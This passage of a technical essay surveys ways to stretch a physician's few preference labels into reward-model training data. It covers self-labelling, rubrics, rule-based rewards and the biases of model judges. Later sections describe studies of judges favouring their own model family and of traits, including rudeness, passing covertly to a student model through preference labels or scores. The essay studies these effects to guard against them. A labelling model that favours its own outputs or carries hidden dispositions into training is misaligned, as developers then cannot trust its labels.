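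The drawback for the physician is that the best and worst of 64 health answers will often differ in obvious ways. Such pairs teach a reward model to avoid terrible advice, but little about the close calls that need a physician's judgement. Removing the less confident synthetic pairs improved Pace and colleagues' results further, but in OpenAI's earlier work on summaries, removing the less confident human labels made the reward model worse. Pace and colleagues suggest that the smaller dataset may explain OpenAI's result, but also that a close call can be worth keeping when a person has judged it. A model's label on the same pair is more likely to be a guess.

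### Labels from the policy itself

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Spread Preference Annotation*, used seed sets as small as the physician's. They started with 2,000 labelled pairs, 3.3% of the public UltraFeedback dataset, and a 7-billion-parameter version of Mistral trained to follow instructions but not on preferences.

They first trained the policy on the 2,000 pairs with DPO. The policy then wrote two answers to each of 8,000 new prompts, and they worked out its preference from the change in its own probabilities. Let π₀ be the policy before any preference training and π the policy after the latest round. Then

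P(a beats b) = sigmoid(β × [log(π(a|x) / π₀(a|x)) − log(π(b|x) / π₀(b|x))]),

where β was 0.1. If training has made answer a 1,000 times as probable as before and answer b only 10 times, the two ratios differ by a factor of 100. The logarithm of 100 is 4.6, so the result is the sigmoid of 0.46, or 0.61, and a gets the label. The comparison with π₀ matters because some answers are probable merely because they are short or use common phrases. When Kim and colleagues left π₀ out, the method worked much less well.

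The policy trained on its own labels and went on to 20,000 new prompts, then 30,000. Kim and colleagues kept every label, but in each round they trained on the 10% of pairs with the lowest confidence as if the label had a 10% chance of being wrong. This adjustment added about one percentage point to the final score, so most of the improvement came from the new pairs.

They tested the policy on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a language model judges a policy's answers to 805 instructions against GPT-4's. After three rounds the policy won 21.1% of comparisons, against 7.7% for DPO on the same 2,000 labels and 10.0% for a similar model trained on all of UltraFeedback. After correcting for the judge's preference for longer answers, the scores were 15.4%, 9.0% and 11.8%, respectively.

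They also varied the size of the seed. These are the results after two rounds.

| Labelled pairs | Win rate, labels alone | Win rate, with self-labelling | Length-corrected, labels alone | Length-corrected, with self-labelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 500 | 5.5% | 11.3% | 7.9% | 10.4% |
| About 1,000 | 5.5% | 13.7% | 7.7% | 12.4% |
| 2,000 | 7.7% | 19.9% | 9.0% | 16.2% |
| 6,000 | 9.3% | 23.8% | 11.4% | 18.5% |

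With about 500 labels, self-labelling doubled the win rate. It also made additional labels more useful, since increasing them from 500 to 2,000 added 8.6 points with self-labelling and 2.2 without it. The physician's second and third weeks of work might therefore be worth more than her first.

The table is a poor test of expert judgement, because the seed labels came from GPT-4's ratings in UltraFeedback and another model judged the result. Some of the gain also came from longer responses. Over three rounds, correcting for length reduced the improvement over DPO from 13 points to 6. On Llama 3, self-labelling raised the uncorrected win rate from 25.4% to 34.8%, but the length-corrected rate only from 24.2% to 25.0%.

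Kim and colleagues also saw a gain without any seed preference labels. When they started from a version of Mistral with more instruction training, the win rate rose from 6.3% to 9.8%. This fits the idea that labels mostly bring out what a model has already learned. A developer therefore can't assume that the expert's labels caused an improvement seen after self-labelling. A fair test would run the same process with no seed, or with another person's labels, and check which policy the expert prefers.

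The choice of seed also made some difference. Kim and colleagues drew three random sets of 2,000 pairs. The ordinary win rates were almost identical, at 19.7% to 20.1%, but the length-corrected rates ranged from 13.8% to 16.4%. With DPO on the seed alone, the length-corrected rates ranged only from 8.7% to 9.5%, so self-labelling seems to have widened the differences between seeds. Three draws are too few to be sure, but a developer with only 500 labels has good reason to choose the pairs deliberately.

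The method also did better than two other ways of labelling the policy's answers. The length-corrected win rate was 11.9% with labels from PairRM and 9.3% with labels from prompting the policy to compare the two answers. PairRM and the method gave similar results after one round, but PairRM did worse after the second. Kim and colleagues suggest that this happened because PairRM stayed fixed while the policy's answers changed.

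All these experiments date from 2024 and used models with at most 14 billion parameters. Mallen and Belrose found that larger models needed fewer labels, so a current model might learn more from 500 pairs. None of these experiments tested that with an expert's labels.

### Collecting labels where the reward model fails

None of the 2024 methods goes back to the labeller once training has started. In the first stage of Skywork-Reward-V2, Liu and colleagues kept using human labels to find where the reward model was weak. They started from an earlier set of 80,000 preference pairs, part of which people verified, so the starting set was not small.

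Language models first wrote a short description for every pair, covering the type of task, how objective and controversial the choice was, what qualities the user would want, and how to judge that pair. People corrected the descriptions for the human-verified, or gold, pairs.

For each gold pair that was difficult for the reward model, Liu and colleagues retrieved up to eight new pairs by comparing both the conversations and these descriptions. They then searched for gold pairs similar to each new pair and gave the labelling models up to eight of them as examples, with the human verdicts. Each model voted several times, and they combined the votes across models.

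In the health example, suppose the reward model wrongly ranks a pair about a child's paracetamol dose. The search finds eight more pairs about children's medicines, and the labelling models judge them using the physician's verdicts on similar questions as examples. A confidence filter would probably have discarded these pairs, whereas this method focuses on difficult cases. The physician must already have judged something similar, though, because the search starts from her verdicts.

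In the second stage, which had no human labelling, Liu and colleagues used two reward models to check the existing labels of the remaining public pairs. One was the best model from the first stage, trained on silver (synthetic) labels, and the other was the gold reward model, trained only on human-verified pairs. Language models judged a pair again, using gold examples, only when the first model's choice differed from the existing label. A pair stayed in the dataset if its label matched the gold reward model's choice and that of either the first model or the language models.

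This could have filled the dataset with the gold reward model's own mistakes, so Liu and colleagues had people check a sample. People agreed with 86% of the labels that the two models kept and with 92% of their reversals. A pair of older reward models doing the same job reached only 71% and 60%. The check is reassuring, but at 86% agreement, people would dispute about 3.6 million of the 26 million labels in the final training set.

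The largest reward model, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks. The best earlier open model, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8, although scores on such benchmarks are only loosely related to one another. An experimental version that also trained on reversed labels from the discarded pairs reached 88.6. On a private set of human judgements, the 8-billion-parameter model agreed with people 81.2% of the time, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o.

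### How much the human labels contributed

Liu and colleagues compared their process with one in which models did all the labelling. They filtered the pairs collected in each round using only a reward model and the votes of language models, without gold examples. These are the average benchmark scores after eight rounds, before the second stage.

| Labels | Unreliable pairs removed | Some removed pairs added back with labels reversed |
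|---|---|---|
| Labelling by models only | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Labelling guided by people | 79.0 | 83.0 |

Training on the same pairs with their original labels gave 72.2, so models alone added 2 points and human guidance added almost 5 more. Reversing rejected labels added another 4 points with human guidance but almost nothing without it, presumably because the models alone couldn't distinguish wrong labels from difficult pairs. The comparison may understate the human contribution, since the version without human guidance reused pairs that the search from gold labels had already selected.

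An experiment on a single round gave a similar result. Filtering by language models improved the reward model by 0.1 points, which could be chance, and filtering by people improved it by 2.3. Liu and colleagues credit a further 0.9 points to showing the language models similar gold pairs. In an early version of the dataset, adding 12 million pairs with unchecked labels to the seed brought no improvement, while 290,000 checked pairs were enough to beat the previous best open model.

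They also measured how often each labelling method matched the gold verdicts. Language models alone matched 75% of them on objective questions and 63% on subjective ones. With human guidance and similar gold examples, they matched 93% and 84%. People working without language models matched 81% and 76%. The comparison may favour methods that use language models, because the annotators had used them when making the gold labels.

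Of all these results, the 93% and 84% come closest to showing that a model can copy careful human judgement on new pairs. But that judgement came from a group of fewer than 20 trained annotators, including some of the researchers, rather than from one expert. They spent between ten seconds and five minutes on each pair and produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in total. Liu and colleagues give only an upper limit of 500,000 verified pairs. The annotators gave priority to objective, uncontroversial pairs and threw out those they couldn't decide, so this process, too, left out some of the cases where an expert could have helped most.

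The price was also different, at 10 to 70 cents a label. Liu and colleagues recommend about 100,000 gold pairs for repeating the process, which would cost $2 million at a physician's rate of $20 each. Their experiments don't show what the same process would achieve with 500 pairs.

In early experiments, which Liu and colleagues describe as under-studied, mixing pairs with opposite preferences led reward models to learn shortcuts such as text formatting. This favours using a single expert, because one physician would produce fewer such conflicts than twenty annotators, as long as she applies the same standard from day to day.

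Liu and colleagues also tested what made the human labels useful. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers improved the reward model by 0.4 points over the seed, which is within the margin of error because the three sets of pairs in the test could differ by up to 0.6 points. The gain was 1.1 points when annotators had the written description of what a good answer needed, and 3.2 when they followed the full protocol, with search engines and language models to check facts. A physician already knows some of what these annotators had to look up, so her unaided choices may be more useful than theirs.

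## Extending the expert's judgement through written criteria

The physician can also say why she prefers an answer. If she writes her reasons down as a rubric, a labelling model can apply them to the other 100,000 pairs without inferring her standard from 500 choices alone. *Constitutional AI* used short, general principles in this way. Developers have since written much narrower criteria, and some use the resulting scores directly as a reward.

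### Rules split into yes-or-no questions

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI used written rules to teach a chat model when and how to refuse unsafe requests. Human labels had caused problems, for example when some annotators ranking answers to requests about self-harm favoured those with a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped people elsewhere. Correcting a preference like this often means relabelling data, whereas a developer can edit a rule.

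Mu and colleagues broke the policy into propositions, which are true-or-false statements such as "the answer contains a short apology" or "the answer criticises the user". Rules rank the combinations of propositions. For a request the model should refuse, a brief, polite refusal ranks above a judgemental one, and both rank above an answer that complies. A language model grades each answer by estimating the probability that each proposition is true. The researchers found that models judged single propositions more accurately than they applied a whole policy at once.

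The reward adds these estimates to the score from an ordinary reward model:

R_total = R_model + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N

Here R_model is a helpfulness score, each φ is a number from the grader, usually the probability that one proposition is true, and each w is a weight. There were 18 to 23 of these terms, depending on the kind of response the policy required.

The researchers marked which propositions were true of 518 answers and used these labels to improve the grader's instructions by hand. On this labelled set, the largest grader judged 94% of propositions correctly and the smallest 44%.

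The weights came from synthetic data. A model wrote four answers of different quality to each of about 6,700 prompts, and the rules determined the ranking. For each better and worse answer, the fitting procedure minimises

max(0, 1 + R_total(worse) − R_total(better)),

which is zero once the better answer leads by at least 1. Suppose R_model is 0.5 for a judgemental refusal and 0.3 for a polite one, and the grader puts the probability of judgemental language at 0.9 and 0.1. With a weight of −1, the totals are −0.4 and 0.2, so the polite refusal leads by 0.6 and the loss is 0.4. With a weight of −2, the totals are −1.3 and 0.1, and the loss is zero. Because there are so few weights, about 300 prompts for each kind of response were enough to fit them.

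Researchers who knew the policy well then judged the trained models without knowing which was which.

| Training | Answers free of unsafe content | Safe requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| With human safety labels | 100.0% | 84.7% |
| With rules | 97.3% | 97.0% |

Mu and colleagues also cut the human safety data down to 518 answers. A mid-sized model trained on these answers scored 81.5 on a combination of the two measures, compared with 94.1 for one trained with rules. The comparison is rough because different people labelled the two sets, but it suggests that a few hundred labels can be more useful for tuning a grader than as preference data.

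This saving depends on already having a policy. Mu and colleagues assumed the people responsible had agreed on one, and expected rules to work less well for subjective tasks such as judging an essay. Judging health answers is partly subjective. A proposition about whether an answer names a warning sign is easy to write, but one about whether it reassures the patient too much is much harder.

### Criteria written for each question

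The safety rules covered whole classes of requests. Good health answers have less in common, so clinicians wrote separate criteria for each of the 5,000 conversations in OpenAI's HealthBench (2025), about 48,000 in all. Each criterion is worth a positive or negative number of points, and a person or a model marks whether the answer meets it (*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action*, 2025).

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics of this kind to train a policy. One version of their reward is the share of the available points that an answer earns:

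r = (w₁c₁ + … + w_kc_k) / (w₁ + … + w_k),

where c is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. In another version, which did slightly better overall, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives a single rating out of ten.

Expert-written rubrics are scarce, so a language model wrote most of the rubrics, using a reference answer in place of an expert. One question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer is to start with about 150, because correcting the acidity too fast is also dangerous. The rubric has separate criteria for the calculation, the safe dose and the reason for the lower dose, among others. An answer that did the calculation correctly but advised giving all 780 could still earn between 38% and 51% of the points, depending on how strictly the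 judge read one criterion.

Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts with several kinds of reward. They tested it on another 1,000, using the physicians' criteria.

| Source of the reward | Score |
|---|---|
| Judge's overall rating | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
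| Rubric by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubric by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

A model given a good answer wrote criteria about as useful as those the physicians wrote, so an expert may only need to supply answers instead of criteria. However, the same small model was the judge in both training and testing, so some of the gains may reflect its biases as a judge.

Criteria written for one question can't be used to label pairs about another, so the physician would have to write a rubric or a reference answer for every new prompt, or leave that to a model. A general rubric avoids this, but when Gunjal and colleagues applied one fixed list of criteria to every prompt, it did worse than criteria written for each prompt because it missed what particular questions required.

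### A wrong dose that no criterion names

Suppose someone with a stomach ulcer asks which painkiller to take for back pain. The ulcer is a contraindication for ibuprofen, meaning it makes the drug unsafe. The physician's rubric gives 5 points for naming the contraindication, 3 for advising a doctor's visit and 2 for plain language.

| Criterion | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Names the contraindication (5) | 5 | 0 |
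| Advises a doctor's visit (3) | 0 | 3 |
| Uses plain language (2) | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 7 | 5 |

Answer A warns against ibuprofen and recommends paracetamol, but gives a daily maximum of 8 grams, twice the usual limit for adults. Answer B recommends no drug and tells the reader to see a doctor before taking anything. The labelling model adds up the points and chooses A, but the physician rejects A as soon as she sees the dose.

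Her rubric doesn't mention doses because she checks them without thinking. She can add a penalty for an unsafe dose, and anything over 2 points would reverse the verdict on this pair. But an answer that met all three criteria and gave the same dose would start with 10 points, so it would need a penalty of more than 5 to fall below B. To put every unsafe answer below every safe one, the penalty would have to exceed 10. A veto expresses her judgement better than points do when one error should disqualify an answer whatever its merits.

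She also has to notice that a criterion is missing. Until she does, the labelling model will make the same error in every pair by ignoring the dose. A model may not find the gap for her. Gunjal and colleagues had a model write rubrics that included criteria for mistakes to avoid, and leaving these criteria out made no difference to the score. They suggest that predicting the most serious mistakes often takes human expertise.

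A developer can also look for missing criteria while the policy is training. The method in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) compares pairs of new answers and adds criteria for faults or merits that the existing list doesn't cover. It improved results by up to 8 percentage points over human-written rubrics alone. Comparing A and B this way might add a criterion about the dose, provided that the model doing the comparison has learned the limit for paracetamol.

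### How closely graders agree with physicians

Even with a complete rubric, physicians disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), which adapts HealthBench for Japan, compares physicians' and model graders' verdicts on 52 cases from the English original. It measures agreement with balanced F1, which has a maximum of 1 and gives equal weight to criteria met and unmet. The model graders agreed with the physicians slightly less (0.667 to 0.674) than the physicians agreed with one another (0.728).

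Some of the disagreement comes from how the criteria are worded. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark with 82,500 test decisions, a judge model scored 0.844 on a similar measure against one group of physicians and 0.808 against another. The hardest cases often involved plausible answers that only implied a medication limit or the threshold for emergency care. A criterion such as "names the contraindication" doesn't specify whether implying it is enough.

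Physicians also differ on whether an answer is correct. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), ten physicians judged short clinical answers. On average, two physicians gave the same verdict 84% of the time, but their kappa, which discounts agreement expected by chance, was only 0.61.

Average agreement can also hide where a grader fails. In *MedRealMM* (2026), GPT-5's chance-corrected agreement with physicians was 0.92 on criteria that describe faults but 0.77 on those that describe merits. According to *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026), no general model matched the agreement between physicians on all five clinical tasks, and three leading models disagreed with one another when they used the same rubric on the same answers. *AI Consilium* (2026) recommends checking a model judge against physicians separately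 for each criterion. A developer who checked only overall agreement could miss a grader that judged plain language reliably but doses poorly.

These studies measure agreement with physicians in general, so the developer still has to compare the grader with the physician whose rubric it applies.

### Deriving criteria from labelled pairs

If the physician can't state her criteria unaided, a model can propose some from her choices. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) defines the task as finding a short list of principles that lets a language model reproduce as many of the original choices as possible. A model suggests principles that would explain the choices and keeps one from each group of similar ones. It then tests these on the pairs and discards those that don't help reproduce the choices. The share of choices reproduced shows how closely the list matches her labelling, and she can read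 the list and correct it.

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, check each criterion earlier. For every labelled pair, a model writes criteria that might explain the choice, and a judge uses them to compare the two answers. If the judge picks the wrong answer, the model revises the criteria, up to ten times.

This produces many near-duplicates, so the next step selects a varied subset. An embedding model turns each criterion into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the method looks for a set with a high value of

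C = ½ log det(I + EᵀE / (ε²m)),

where m is the number of criteria, the columns of E are their vectors and ε is 0.5. One criterion with a vector of length 1 gives 0.80. Adding a second with the same meaning leaves C at 0.80, and adding an unrelated one raises it to 1.10. "Lists warning signs" and "mentions danger symptoms" would therefore count for little more than either alone. The process stopped after 70 pairs, when new criteria no longer added enough, and left about 60 criteria under five headings.

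The next table gives average accuracy on four benchmarks for three models acting as judges.

| Help given to the judge | Qwen3, 8 billion | Qwen3, 32 billion | Claude 4 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.8% | 82.5% | 86.3% |
| Five labelled pairs as examples | 79.3% | 81.5% | 85.2% |
| Principles from Inverse Constitutional AI | 84.5% | 83.5% | 87.8% |
| Criteria from Xie and colleagues' method | 84.6% | 86.3% | 88.9% |

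All the judges improved with criteria but not with examples, though the comparison was uneven because they were given only five examples, while the criteria were drawn from 70 pairs. Xie and colleagues emphasise that the smaller Qwen judge beat the 82.0% average of a version of Skywork-Reward-V2 built on 26 million pairs. But the judge nearly matched that score without criteria, so the 70 pairs account for only a small part of its ability. Another version of Skywork-Reward-V2 averaged 90.9%, better than any judge in the table.

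The criteria seemed to reduce the common bias towards style. Xie and colleagues trained a policy on pairs their judge had labelled. Correcting for style raised that policy's win rate on a chat benchmark from 54.2% to 57.0%, but lowered the win rate of a policy trained on Skywork's labels from 55.1% to 50.3%.

In their results, the smaller judge's average was almost the same with criteria from human labels (84.6%) as with criteria from GPT-4's labels (84.4%). This is less encouraging for someone who wants to copy one expert, because the method may mostly recover qualities that any labeller would approve of. None of the four benchmarks tests whether it would also recover a preference peculiar to the physician, such as her dislike of long reassurance.

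### Asking experts about the cases on which models disagree

In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of writing down an expert's judgement. They worked with two education experts classifying what maths tutors do in online lessons. The experts had a codebook of written instructions for applying 29 labels. Six language models used an early draft of it to label 6,595 remarks by tutors.

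Disagreement among the models showed where the instructions might be unclear. He, Zhou and colleagues measured it for each remark as

D = −(Σ p log₂ p) / log₂ n,

where p is the share of models that chose a given label, the sum runs over all the labels chosen, and n is the number of models. D is 0 if all six models agree, 0.39 if they split three against three, and 1 if each chooses a different label.

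The experts then worked on codebook entries and remarks selected using this measure. In one procedure they edited a model's proposed revisions. In another they answered questions a model generated about unclear rules, such as how to distinguish two similar labels. In a third they labelled difficult remarks and explained each choice, and a model rewrote the codebook from their 120 labels and explanations. The accuracy figures below show how often models using each codebook matched the experts on 4,032 other remarks. The figures for editing and for answering questions are from the best version tested of each.

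| Codebook | Accuracy | Hours per expert |
|---|---|---|
| Early draft | 53.4% | |
| Revised by a model alone | 53.1% | 0 |
| Experts edited the model's revisions | 53.7% | 0.9 |
| Experts answered questions | 60.5% | 3.0 |
| Experts labelled difficult cases and explained them | 64.9% | 2.8 |
| Experts' own revision over six months | 57.8% | About 300 |

The 300 hours are the experts' own estimate for the whole project, including labelling the test remarks. The experts had finished that project before they tried the faster procedures, and they labelled the difficult cases last, when they had the most practice. An expert new to the task would probably need much longer than three hours.

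Still, editing the rules barely improved accuracy, while judging cases and explaining them raised it by 11.5 points. If the same holds for health answers, it would be better to show the physician pairs on which several models disagree and ask for a choice and a reason than to have her proofread a rubric. A model could then turn her reasons into criteria. This won't uncover mistakes that the models share. If they all accept 8 grams of paracetamol, for example, the physician won't see that pair.

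### What experts leave unwritten

In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tried to predict individual experts' scores. Three researchers in language processing and six people from the IT industry, with 6.4 years of experience on average, had scored patent-based business proposals on six dimensions, including technical validity, market size and innovativeness. Each expert later described their background, explained how they scored each dimension and gave reasons for their scores on a few examples.

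Lin and colleagues adapted an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to each expert and counted how often its score exactly matched the expert's. Averaged over the nine experts, the scores matched 16% of the time when the model had no information about the person, 27% with a few scored examples in the prompt, and 33% after fine-tuning on the expert's scores. Even with the best method for each expert, the match rate ranged from 23% to 46%.

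One test of the written criteria used model editing, which makes small, targeted changes to a model's weights. With the expert's background alone, accuracy was 29%. Adding the stated criteria lowered accuracy for seven of the nine experts, and the average across all nine fell by 3 points. When their reasoning was added as well, accuracy was 5 points lower than with background alone.

One explanation is that the experts relied on knowledge they couldn't put into words. They also wrote their criteria after scoring the proposals, so they may have described a tidier process than the one they followed. Or the problem may be model editing, which researchers developed mainly to change facts. Lin and colleagues didn't test the simplest alternative, putting the criteria in a stronger model's prompt, so the result doesn't show that written criteria are useless.

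The experts' own scores also changed over time. When experts scored some proposals again about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores were the same, although the others moved by just one point. These percentages could come from as few as eight scores. If they are typical, an expert would match her own earlier scores hardly more often than the best models did. Choices between two answers may be more stable, because a one-point change often leaves the same answer ahead.

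Some kinds of judgement were much harder to copy than others. With model editing, average accuracy was 33% to 36% on technical validity, market size and specificity, but only 4% to 10% on innovativeness, the need for the product and competitive advantage. Lin and colleagues think the harder judgements depend more on outside knowledge and personal values. A similar judgement in health answers might be how much risk to accept before sending a patient to hospital.

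### Choosing between criteria and examples

A colleague could read the physician's painkiller rubric in a minute and ask why it doesn't mention doses. Finding the same gap in 500 labelled pairs, or in a model trained on them, would take careful testing. Criteria can also apply to subjects that her pairs don't cover. For example, a grader can apply "names the contraindication" to a drug that appears in none of the pairs, provided the grader knows what the contraindication is. Xie and colleagues found some evidence of this transfer when criteria from general conversations improved their judges' accuracy by 2.6 points on maths and 2.1 on code. They warn that such criteria may miss what matters in a specialised field.

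Examples can record a judgement that the expert never states. In one of her 500 labels, for example, she might prefer answer B to answer A because she objects to the dose in A. But a model could equally learn from that label that she likes answers that recommend a doctor, as B does, unless other pairs include a safe answer that doesn't mention one.

None of these experiments tested whether a capable model predicts one expert's later choices better from her written criteria or from her labelled pairs. Lin and colleagues came closest, and their results favour examples. The codebook study suggests that the best criteria also come from examples.

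A developer can check the rubric and the expert's choices against each other. If the physician's rubric reproduces 85% of her 500 choices, it picks the answer she rejected in the other 75 pairs. At five minutes each, she could review those in a little over six hours. One would be the pair about the ulcer, which would show her that the rubric needs a rule about doses. The revised rubric would fit these 500 pairs better than others, so the developer should test it on new ones.

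In some of the 75 pairs, she may stand by her choice without being able to explain it. Mu and colleagues suggest combining rules with human preference data for qualities that are hard to define, and these pairs are good first candidates for that data. They can go into the reward model's training data with her label, even though no criterion accounts for it.

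## What the labelling model adds of its own

A rubric or 500 labelled pairs can't settle every choice in 100,000 new pairs. Suppose two answers about a child's fever both name the warning signs and give a safe dose, but one is twice as long. If nothing in the physician's labels bears on length, the labelling model still has to choose one, and it uses preferences from its own training. Synthetic labels therefore combine her judgement with the model's.

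The labelling model's own preference can reverse the annotator's across the full dataset. Suppose her labels determine the choice in 60% of the pairs, and the shorter answer wins 60% of these because she likes brevity. The model decides the other 40% by itself and picks the longer answer 80% of the time. The shorter answer then wins only 44% of all pairs (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2), and the reward model learns to slightly prefer longer answers.

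To see how much the expert's labels matter, a developer can have the model label the same pairs twice, once with her verdicts in the prompt and once without. If 85% of the labels stay the same, her verdicts changed the other 15%. The unchanged labels may also match her judgement, but the model's own preferences aren't neutral. Model judges have tended, for example, to agree with crowdworkers more than with experts.

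### The order of the answers

Labelling models often favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. In *BayesJudge* (2026), three models judged pairs of summaries in both orders. Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict depended on the order for 908 pairs. It chose whichever summary came second for 794 of them, and whichever came first for one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's verdict depended on the order for only 142 pairs, and its preference for the second summary was much weaker.

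GPT-4o-mini also favoured the second summary in that test. But in a small study, *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), it favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. The direction of the bias seems to depend on the task or the prompt as well as the model, so a developer has to measure it on the pairs being labelled.

Stronger models usually, but not always, have less position bias. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measures how far the first answer's share of wins differs from one half. The difference was 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, so Qwen chose one position about 69% of the time. But in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), swapping the order of the answers made GPT-5.2's verdicts inconsistent on 55.6% of the pairs in one dataset.

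The simplest remedy is to show each pair once, in random order. When the model chooses by position, its label is then random, so the error is no longer systematic. If the model did this on 55.6% of pairs, as GPT-5.2 did, half of those labels, or 27.8% of the total, would be wrong. By the earlier rule for noisy labels, each label would be worth about 0.20 of a clean one.

The developer could instead judge every pair in both orders and drop the contradictions, as Nvidia did for Nemotron-4. This would keep 44.4% of the pairs, free of position errors. Each pair takes two judgements, so the method yields 0.22 clean labels per judgement, hardly better than random order. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that position bias is strongest when the answers are similar in quality, so swapping, like a confidence filter, also removes many of those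 pairs.

### Length and style

Random order deals with position bias, but a developer can't randomise length in the same way, because it is part of the answer.

Judges also differ in whether they favour shorter or longer answers. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026) tested existing reward models on pairs in which the more concise answer was better. In question answering, Skywork-Reward-8B picked the better answer 37% of the time and SFR-Judge-8B 98%. When the more complete answer was better, they picked it 50% and 58% of the time. A labelling model with either bias could look accurate on one set of pairs and fail on another.

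A reward model can also learn to use length as a shortcut when the labelling model has no bias towards long or short answers. Franzone and colleagues built legal preference pairs in which declining to answer was right if the retrieved documents didn't contain the answer. Refusals averaged about 11 tokens (words or parts of words), while the answers paired with them averaged roughly 100. A reward model could therefore learn to compare lengths instead of checking the documents.

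In one study, researchers rewrote the refusals and poor answers to match the good answers in length. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on the rewritten pairs chose correctly 81.8% of the time, compared with 61.9% for one trained on the originals. The test set also contained rewritten pairs, so some of the gain may come from training on similar material.

### Favouring related models

A labelling model is unlikely to catch a mistake it would make itself. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used language models to grade other models' answers to exam questions. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted a wrong answer whenever it had made the same error. Judges most overrated models from their own company or family.

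Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, tested whether judge models favour models trained on their own output. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts, and trained a separate copy of a small model on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the trained copies against each other.

The leakage score measures how far a student's win rate when judged by its own teacher exceeds its average win rate under the two teachers. If GPT-4o's student wins 60% of comparisons judged by GPT-4o but only 40% of those judged by Gemini, its average is 50%, and the 10-point excess is 20% of that average. The score is the mean of this relative excess for the two students. The table gives results for GPT-4o and Gemini, with Mistral-7B as the student model.

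| How the judge relates to the source of the training answers | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The same model | 23.6% |
| The source was itself trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| A different model from the same series | 8.9% |
| An older series from the same family | 2.8% |

Between GPT-4o and Llama the score was close to zero, so the bias isn't universal. The score also fell to 5.2% when the teachers only chose between two answers and the student learned from their choices through DPO. This setup is the closest to synthetic labelling, and the result suggests that a model's labels pass on much less of its style than its written answers do.

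The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers, but a small classifier correctly identified which of the three students had written an answer 82% of the time. In a later test, rewriting the answers to remove stylistic differences cut the bias score for GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, which suggests that style accounts for much of the bias. If the same model supplies the labels and evaluates the finished health assistant, the developer may mistake closer agreement with that model's preferences for improvement. The physician's verdicts on a sample of answers would distinguish the two.

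### Traits passed on through unrelated data

Subliminal learning is the transfer of a trait through data that don't mention it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the original 2025 experiment. The experimenters told a model that it loved cats, had it continue lists of numbers, and discarded any output that contained anything other than numbers. They then trained a second model on the remaining lists, and that model became more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal.

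*Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) found that preference labels can also carry a trait of the judge. A neutral model wrote five lists of numbers for each prompt. The judge, a copy of the same model told to love a certain animal, scored each list by how much more probable that instruction made it. The highest-scoring list became the preferred answer and the lowest-scoring the rejected one. Training on these pairs shifted the neutral model towards the judge's animal, and reversing the labels shifted it away, though the effect was weak for pandas.

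This set-up favours transfer, because comparing the two instructions isolates the trait from everything else that affects the judge's verdict. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) removed that advantage by training the student model directly on the judge's full score. Of the 46 usable combinations of student, judge, type of text and pair of animals they tested, 17 showed transfer at a false-discovery rate of 5%. The shifts were small, and in several of these cases the student still named the same animals in its answers. But when they used judges that favoured rude, harsh or persuasive answers, some of these dispositions reached the student's answers.

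According to Kim and Choi, earlier work found that transfer requires the two models to share a base model, or at least a similar internal link between inputs and outputs. A list of numbers can make a model favour cats only if the same weights happen to affect both the numbers and the preference. Kim and Choi's results fit this explanation. Judges from another model family also showed their trait in their scores, but they favoured different lists, and the student didn't measurably acquire the trait.

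Nief and colleagues doubt that the effect is robust even between related models. It appeared when they used LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on to a model's weights, but disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. With the same system prompt in training and testing, one model mentioned wolves in up to 50% of its answers, compared with 9% before training. When tested without the prompt, it mentioned them in at most 13%.

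The experiments used text written by the teacher, so they don't rule out transfer through labels. Nobody has shown that such transfer matters for labels on ordinary health answers, where the content of the answers influences the judge far more than a hidden trait would. Choosing a labelling model from a different family than the policy is still an easy precaution.

### When judges agree with one another

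A developer might hope that several labelling models would cancel out one another's biases. This works only as far as their errors are independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested this on preference pairs with trusted labels. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of ρ, their votes contain about as much independent evidence as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

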